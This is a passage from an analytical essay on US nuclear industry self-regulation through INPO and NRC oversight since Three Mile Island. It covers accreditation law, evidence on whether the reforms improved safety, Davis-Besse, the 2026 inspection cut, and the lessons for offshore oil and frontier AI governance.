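Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote the dissent. She objected that a company could now make information secret just by routinely withholding it, without a judge considering whether disclosure would do any harm. The NRC had conceded that it could demand the same information. The reports would also have shown the public how well the NRC responded to known hazards, the kind of information the Act is meant to provide.

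Secrecy is easier to defend for event reports, which depend on employees admitting mistakes, than for grades, which are INPO's own conclusions and could be published without naming anyone who spoke to the evaluators. Public grades would bring pressure from residents and investors, although companies might then dispute their grades and managers might coach their staff before a visit. INPO itself saw the value of publicity in the 1980s, when Pate promised that utilities that missed its deadlines for accrediting their training would be publicly identified and "suffer considerable public embarrassment".

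### Could the NRC leave training to INPO?

Accreditation is the part of INPO's work most closely tied to the law. In January 1983, Congress gave the NRC a year to issue regulations "or other appropriate Commission regulatory guidance" on training. When NRC staff proposed a rule in February 1984, INPO's retiring president, Eugene Wilkinson, warned that it would "bring most of the industry accreditation effort to a halt". The industry feared that a rule would lead companies to aim only for the legal minimum.

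The commissioners largely gave way. In 1985 they issued a policy statement that listed five essential elements of good training and encouraged companies to have INPO accredit their programmes, but they required neither. They judged from the results that accreditation was working and renewed the policy in 1988, and Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued.

In *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the court agreed with Public Citizen (Wald, 1990). Wald accepted that "guidance" could mean advice, but noted that the statute also said the guidance must "establish" instructional "requirements", which a company cannot be free to ignore. The NRC's lawyer had conceded that the agency could not punish a company just for departing from the policy statement. Wald told the NRC and the industry that Congress was the place to argue that binding rules would make plants less safe.

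The NRC responded in 1993 with a rule, 10 CFR 50.120, that requires companies to base training on a systematic analysis of what each job involves. INPO's programme already worked this way, and the NRC accepts accreditation under it as a means of compliance.

The arrangement has some safeguards. Five members of a larger accrediting board decide each case, and three of the five come from outside the nuclear utilities. Programmes come up for renewal every six years. The NRC nominates some of the board's members and observes its meetings. If the board puts a programme on probation, NRC staff read INPO's report and decide whether there is a safety problem. INPO's standard is higher than the NRC's, so a programme can be on probation without the company having broken the law.

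Accreditation was still running in 2026, so the industry's prediction that a rule would end it was wrong. But the NRC had rejected an earlier draft as too prescriptive and wrote the rule to fit INPO's programme. The industry might have had more reason to worry if the NRC had imposed its own detailed syllabus.

### Hostages of each other

Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book on nuclear safety after Three Mile Island, tried to explain why competing companies would submit to any of this. The argument has five premises:

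1. An accident at any plant harms every company that runs one.
2. The companies know this.
3. They can see how well each other's plants perform.
4. They can punish a company that falls behind.
5. A government regulator stands behind them.

If all five hold, each company has a selfish reason to accept INPO's discipline and to insist that others accept it too.

There is good evidence that a serious accident harms the whole industry. The Fukushima disaster halted an expected revival of nuclear construction in the United States and led Germany to close its reactors. But a lesser failure, like the shutdown at Peach Bottom, mostly hurts the plant's owners. Other companies therefore have less reason to intervene when a plant is badly run but has not had a serious accident, even though intervention would do the most good then.

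INPO's founders set it up without waiting for the government, so they clearly understood their shared risk. But a company can sincerely want strict discipline for the industry and still dismiss criticism of itself. Understanding the risk did not help Philadelphia Electric, because its executives did not believe that their own company was the weak one.

INPO's members see much of each other's performance through the rankings, the shared data and the staff they lend to evaluation teams. But a team that visits every year or two can miss what happens on a quiet night shift. Evaluations also did not prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse, which INPO's 2004 safety culture principles cite as an example of the consequences of neglecting a plant's safety environment.

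INPO's power to punish is weaker. Its board consists of executives from the companies it grades, who may one day need leniency themselves. Place says these executives expect INPO to be demanding, and INPO did send blunt letters to Philadelphia Electric, but the letters achieved little until the NRC acted.

That makes the regulator's backing the most important of the five premises, and it is under strain. Nieh cited the industry's performance and INPO's work as grounds for confidence in changes to the NRC's programmes in the NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), the transcript of a public discussion with INPO's chief executive. He has also used the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer inspections. This is partly reasonable, because inspectors' time is better spent on weak plants than on strong ones. But INPO's influence depends partly on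 companies' fear of the NRC, so the NRC cannot safely treat INPO as a replacement for its own scrutiny. With fewer inspections, the NRC may learn too late that it needs to use its power to shut a plant.

### The new reactor companies

In April 2026 nine companies were taking part in an Energy Department pilot programme to get new kinds of reactor running quickly. Camacho found that only one of them, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for suppliers, a looser affiliation than full membership. Oklo hoped to join that year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might take part in INPO's programmes, and the other four either did not reply or did not say.

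Some of their reasons are commercial. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, told Camacho that businesses question any cost that does not add directly to profit, and that newcomers have not yet seen the gains in reliability that established members have. The newcomers also want to protect their designs from competitors. Aalo's adviser argued that applying INPO's model to small reactors needs careful thought first, and that the company could not fully commit before it knew how the NRC would oversee them.

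INPO replies that an accident at a new company's reactor would damage everyone's standing with the public. Place told Gallier that people make mistakes at any plant, whatever its design, and that much of the equipment outside the reactor is similar. INPO also has experience with a novel gas-cooled plant in China. It offers newcomers confidentiality agreements and a committee through which they can influence how INPO adapts. On cost, Place says that recovering from even a simple scram costs roughly $10 million. But that figure comes from large plants, so a company with a very small reactor may reasonably doubt that it would save as much.

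INPO is right that the industry shares the risk of an accident, but that risk alone does not give a newcomer a reason to join. A start-up benefits from the industry's good reputation whether or not it pays dues, and the established companies would suffer if it had an accident but have no power over it. The start-ups also lack the conditions that Ellis says helped INPO. The original members were regional utilities that competed little, used nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect. The start-ups have different designs and compete for the same investors. Those in the pilot also have authorisation from the Energy Department, so the NRC does not back INPO in the same way, and Place said in January that INPO had not decided what its role in the pilot would be.

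On 21 July 2026 TerraPower announced that it had become the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as an operating member (*TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, Nuclear News, 2026). Its plant in Wyoming will use liquid sodium as a coolant, so unfamiliar technology evidently doesn't prevent a company from joining. But TerraPower was not in the pilot and was already in the supplier programme. It is also building a 345-megawatt power station under an NRC permit, so it resembles INPO's existing members far more than a microreactor company does.

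Other start-ups may follow as they get closer to operating. Many plan to run their own reactors and will need help with training. Those that seek a licence under the NRC's older procedures, Parts 50 and 52, must meet the 1993 training rule. Insurers may press them too, since insurers refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

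## Whether the reforms made plants safer, and whether INPO can be copied

INPO asks the reactor start-ups to join on the strength of the existing plants' record, and the NRC cites the same record as a reason to inspect those plants less. The record is good, but people who call the reforms effective may mean four different things, and the evidence is much better for some than for others:

- The companies did what the NRC required. Audits and counts of equipment and staff bear on this.
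- Plants have fewer operating upsets, such as scrams. The operating record shows this directly.
- Damage to a reactor core has become less likely. No commercial plant in the United States has had a core melt since 1979, so analysts have to infer this from near misses and calculations.
- The benefits were worth the cost. This requires a value for accidents that did not happen.

### The record since 1979

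The companies did put effort into the reforms. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, report that the industry had 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988, and that its training staff grew eightfold in a decade. The number of operating plants rose by only 66%. But NRC auditors found faults in the safety parameter displays, which shows that a company can install equipment without meeting the requirement.

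Unplanned scrams became much rarer. The 47 plants studied by David and colleagues averaged about 5.4 each per year in 1976–79, 3.7 in 1980–85 and 1.8 in 1986–91, based on the paper's outage figures. The decline continued. According to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the industry has averaged about half as many scrams a year since 2020 as it did in 2000–04, despite a slight recent rise. Some reactors closed in the meantime, but the drop per reactor is essentially the same.

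Plants also produce far more electricity. Their capacity factor, the share of their maximum possible annual output that they actually produce, rose from 48% in 1971 to an average of about 90% in the decade to 2011, according to Reliabilityweb. One reason is that the average refuelling shutdown fell from 80 days in 1997 to 33 in 2017 (Benson 2019, *Unbundling the Atom*). Higher output is weak evidence about safety, because a plant can avoid losing output by ignoring a fault instead of stopping to repair it.

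The best evidence on core damage is the NRC's yearly count of "precursors", which are events or faults calculated to have at least a one-in-a-million chance of leading to core damage. The count fell by about 60% between 2000 and 2024. But it gives a minor fault the same weight as a near-disaster, and it starts two decades after the reforms.

### What caused the improvement

Much else changed in these decades. Operators gained experience, engineers fixed weaknesses in early designs, and about half the reactors got new owners. The reforms also applied to every American plant, so there is no unreformed group to compare them with.

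David and colleagues tried to get round this by looking closely at when and where the improvement happened. They followed 5,349 periods of operation, each running from a restart to the next shutdown, between 1976 and 1991. A simple count of outages per year flatters a plant that spends months shut down, so they estimated the risk of an unplanned outage while a plant was running:

h(t) = λ(t) × exp(a + bx)

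h(t) is the risk after a plant has run for time t, and λ(t) is the pattern of risk over time that all plants share. The term a is a plant's own level of risk in a given period, and bx adjusts for factors such as the time since refuelling and the length of the last outage. Comparing a plant's values of a across periods shows how its risk changed, other things being equal.

Average risk fell to 0.80 of its pre-accident level in 1980–85 and to 0.51 in 1986–91. Risk fell significantly at 27 of the 47 plants and rose significantly at none. Peach Bottom's two reactors were still at 0.95 and 0.96 of their pre-accident levels in 1986–91, which fits INPO's poor opinion of the plant.

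David and colleagues give two reasons to credit the reforms. Plants normally improve quickly when new and then level off, but these plants improved faster in their second decade, when slow changes such as new training and control rooms should have taken effect. The plants with the worst records also improved most, and the NRC and INPO had the most reason to press those plants.

The timing is the better argument, because plants with unusually bad results tend to move back towards the average whatever anyone does. David and colleagues reply that the best plants should then have got worse, and they did not. But if all plants were also improving, the two effects would roughly cancel out at the best plants and add up at the worst, which is close to what happened. The reforms probably did reduce upsets, but the study cannot show how much of the reduction was due to the NRC and how much to INPO.

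Outage risk is also an imperfect measure of safety. Before the accident, Three Mile Island's first reactor had the lowest outage risk of all 47 plants, at a quarter of the average, even though it had the same valve flaw as the second reactor, which was damaged in the accident.

*Uranium Triangle* (2022) examines one possible cause of safer operation, the time the government spent reviewing a reactor's operating licence. Reactors whose reviews were 10% longer had about 4% fewer reportable safety events per month once they were running. The result holds under many statistical controls, but plants with long reviews may have differed in ways the controls did not capture.

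Ownership may matter too. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that compete in wholesale electricity markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared how safety changed at these reactors and at the ones that utilities kept. Safety at the sold reactors was no worse and possibly better on measures including unplanned power changes, fires and workers' exposure to radiation, although many people had feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman attributes this to the large amount of money an owner loses when a plant is shut.

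Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in this kind of analysis and found a much smaller effect, which became statistically insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply. The claim that the sales improved safety is therefore doubtful, but neither study found that the sales made plants less safe. Hausman cautions that the result depends on a strict regulator that can close unsafe plants, and might not hold for a plant whose owner expects to close it soon.

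Experience alone does not explain the rise in output. French plants gained experience too, and were once more reliable than American ones, but from 2009 to 2018 they were available 73% of the time, compared with 92% for American plants, according to Benson. He finds that market reforms were associated with large improvements in the United States and Canada, and with modest or no improvements elsewhere.

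The research that tries to isolate INPO's effect is a master's thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (Khan, 1998). Khan built a computer model of how information moves between INPO and the industry and connected it to an existing model of a nuclear utility. Camacho reports that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output in the simulation. This shows how INPO could improve a plant, but not whether it did, because the results depend on Khan's assumptions about learning.

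### Davis-Besse

The hardest case for both the NRC and INPO is the corrosion at Davis-Besse. In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor's lid found a cavity about the size of a football. Cooling water containing boric acid, which operators add to help control the nuclear reaction, had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed for that purpose, held back the high-pressure water inside.

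The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had let acid deposits build up on the lid for years. GAO found in 2004 that the resident inspectors knew about some of the signs, including rust particles that kept clogging filters, but did not recognise what they meant. INPO's evaluators also failed to get the company to act.

In 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles, NRC headquarters asked for inspections by the end of the year and drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse if FirstEnergy did not comply. It then let the plant run until mid-February 2002. The agency's inspector general concluded that concern about the cost to FirstEnergy had strongly influenced the decision.

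Afterwards the plant stayed shut for two years. The NRC ordered regular inspections of reactor lids, fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million and added safety culture to its assessments of plants. INPO told its members to examine their own safety culture and issued principles for it in 2004.

Davis-Besse shows how much the usual statistics can miss. Corrosion does not cause scrams, and the plant kept producing electricity while its reactor lid corroded. The NRC later calculated that the plant's condition had created about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage over a year. The event counts as a single precursor, although that probability is 6,000 times the threshold for being counted.

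In the system's defence, workers found the cavity because the NRC had demanded an inspection based on lessons from other plants. But nobody was looking for a hole in the lid, and the lining might not have held for much longer.

### Cost and complexity

The reforms were expensive. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as a natural experiment in which regulation suddenly and permanently became stricter. By their estimate, the new regime eliminated more than 90% of the expected gains from keeping existing plants running. Part of that loss came from state commissions rather than the NRC's safety rules, because the commissions became less willing to let companies pass operating costs on to customers.

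Utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978, the year before the accident, so the reforms did not start the collapse in new construction that critics also blame on them. The rules did raise costs and cause delays, however, and may have prolonged the slump.

David and colleagues calculate that companies also saved $48 million a year on replacement electricity at the 27 plants where outage risk fell significantly. That is slightly more than INPO's 1985 budget of $44 million, but much less than the cost of rebuilding control rooms and retraining staff across the industry. Whether the reforms paid for themselves therefore depends mostly on how many serious accidents they prevented, which nobody can measure. They would not have needed to prevent many, because one more accident like Three Mile Island would have cost billions of dollars.

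The sociologist Charles Perrow made a different objection in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that extra safeguards can make a plant more dangerous, because each one adds parts that can fail and interact in ways nobody foresaw. At the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966, for example, a metal plate that engineers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

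Perrow's argument applies to scrams too. A scram is a safeguard, but it strains equipment and relies on safety systems that could fail. Operators may also get careless if scrams become routine. Avoiding needless scrams therefore improves safety, and the industry has avoided a great many. Some other reforms, especially the symptom-based procedures, made operators' work simpler.

The fall in precursors also suggests that new safeguards have done more good than harm, at least since 2000. The damage at Davis-Besse developed over years and left visible signs, so complexity was not the problem there. Perrow's argument gives engineers a good reason to test each new safeguard for side effects, but it does not show that the reforms as a whole were a mistake.

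### The 2026 inspection cut

What produced the good record began to matter in practice on 25 March 2026, when the NRC's commissioners voted to cut baseline inspection, the minimum that every operating plant receives, by 38%. The yearly total falls from 2,018 hours to 1,245, according to Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026).

The NRC argues that plants have improved much more than inspection has shrunk. Since 2000, precursors and scrams have fallen by half or more and serious inspection findings have dropped sharply, while required inspection hours were only 7% lower. Staff also found that some inspections rarely identified anything important. Companies must still correct every violation, and plants keep their resident inspectors.

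Critics reply that inspections may partly explain the good record. An NRC employee told Nilsen, in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, that inspectors had found problems plant operators had missed, some of them significant. The employee did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident but thought inspectors would overlook things. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, pointed to Fukushima, where the Japanese government had in effect let the operator police itself. Another former commissioner, Stephen Burns, said a reduction was not wrong in itself but needed careful evaluation.

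The critics are right about the weakness in the NRC's reasoning. Inspection hours hardly changed for 25 years, so the record shows how plants perform with about 2,000 hours of inspection a year but gives very little evidence of how they would perform with 1,245. The NRC staff attributed the improvement to better maintenance and equipment, among other things, and acknowledged that they could not calculate how many hours were needed.

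A lack of inspection findings does not necessarily mean that plants are safe. Minor findings hit a low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again afterwards. The NRC has now also raised the threshold for recording minor problems, so the number of findings will fall even if plants get no safer.

Some of the cuts are hard to justify even on the NRC's own argument. The inspection of how companies find and fix their own problems produces more findings than any other. A team of four used to do it every two years, and a team of two will now do it every three, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*. That cuts inspector visits per year by two thirds. Staff had wanted to abolish the separate team inspection.

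The commissioners cut engineering inspections further than their staff had proposed, choosing one combined inspection every three years instead of one a year. They also asked for a review of the new inspection's effectiveness after 24 months. If the NRC spreads the visits evenly, about a third of plants will not yet have had the inspection by then.

The NRC could have tested its case by cutting hours at some plants first and comparing them with the rest. It can still restore hours if performance gets worse, but that may be difficult. In May 2026 Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026).

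### The oil industry's version

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster urged the oil industry to set up a safety institute like INPO. It wanted the institute to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, because a lobbying organisation could not credibly police its own members.

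In 2011 the offshore oil industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety within the American Petroleum Institute (API). The centre collects data on incidents, shares lessons and accredits the outside auditors who check companies' safety management systems. These services are useful, but unlike INPO, the centre does not send staff from competing companies to grade each operation or rank companies in front of their chief executives.

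The oil companies had a reason to police each other, since the government had responded to the spill by suspending deepwater drilling for everyone. But they competed for the same oil and guarded their technology, and contractors did much of the work on a rig. Their shared risk was therefore not enough to produce another INPO.

### Frontier AI

Some researchers now propose a similar arrangement for the companies that develop the most advanced AI systems. Cristian Trout, who studies insurance against AI risks, argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that the law should follow the nuclear precedent. An AI disaster could cost far more than the developer is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit is too weak a deterrent. Trout would make developers liable up to a limit for catastrophes, regardless of fault, and require them to insure against that liability. Insurers would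 have a financial reason to study the risks, monitor developers and press for better safety rules. Trout presents this as a supplement to regulation.

INPO and the utilities' insurer, NEIL, show that such pressure can work, but under conditions that AI companies meet only in part:

| Condition | Do frontier AI companies meet it? |
|---|---|
| An accident at one company harms the others | Partly. A disaster could bring restrictions on all of them, but customers might also move to a rival. |
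| Companies can judge each other's safety | Partly. They use similar methods and can test each other's public products, but they cannot see unreleased systems. |
| Companies can share lessons without losing business | Mostly not. They compete directly and guard their methods. |
| Members can punish a weak performer | Mostly not. They have no equivalent of INPO's rankings or of NEIL. |
| A regulator can shut down a dangerous operation | Not in the United States, where no agency licenses AI models as the NRC licenses reactors. |

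There are few leading AI developers, so they would be easier to organise than the offshore oil industry. But developers outside the group could still cause a disaster, and a company that has published a model for anyone to download cannot recall it.

NEIL is also an imperfect model for the insurer. It covers damage to the companies' own plants and the cost of lost output, while separate insurance covers harm to the public. The owner of a reactor whose core melts loses an asset worth billions, but an AI developer could do great harm to other people without losing anything comparable. The insurance against harm to others that Trout proposes would therefore matter more for AI. It would also be harder to price, because insurers have no history of catastrophic AI losses and no established way to calculate their likelihood.

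The lack of a regulator is the most serious gap, since INPO's warnings achieved little at Peach Bottom until the NRC shut the plant. Compulsory insurance could fill part of that gap, but only if a government enforced the requirement. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a proposal modelled instead on FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulator, which a federal agency supervises.
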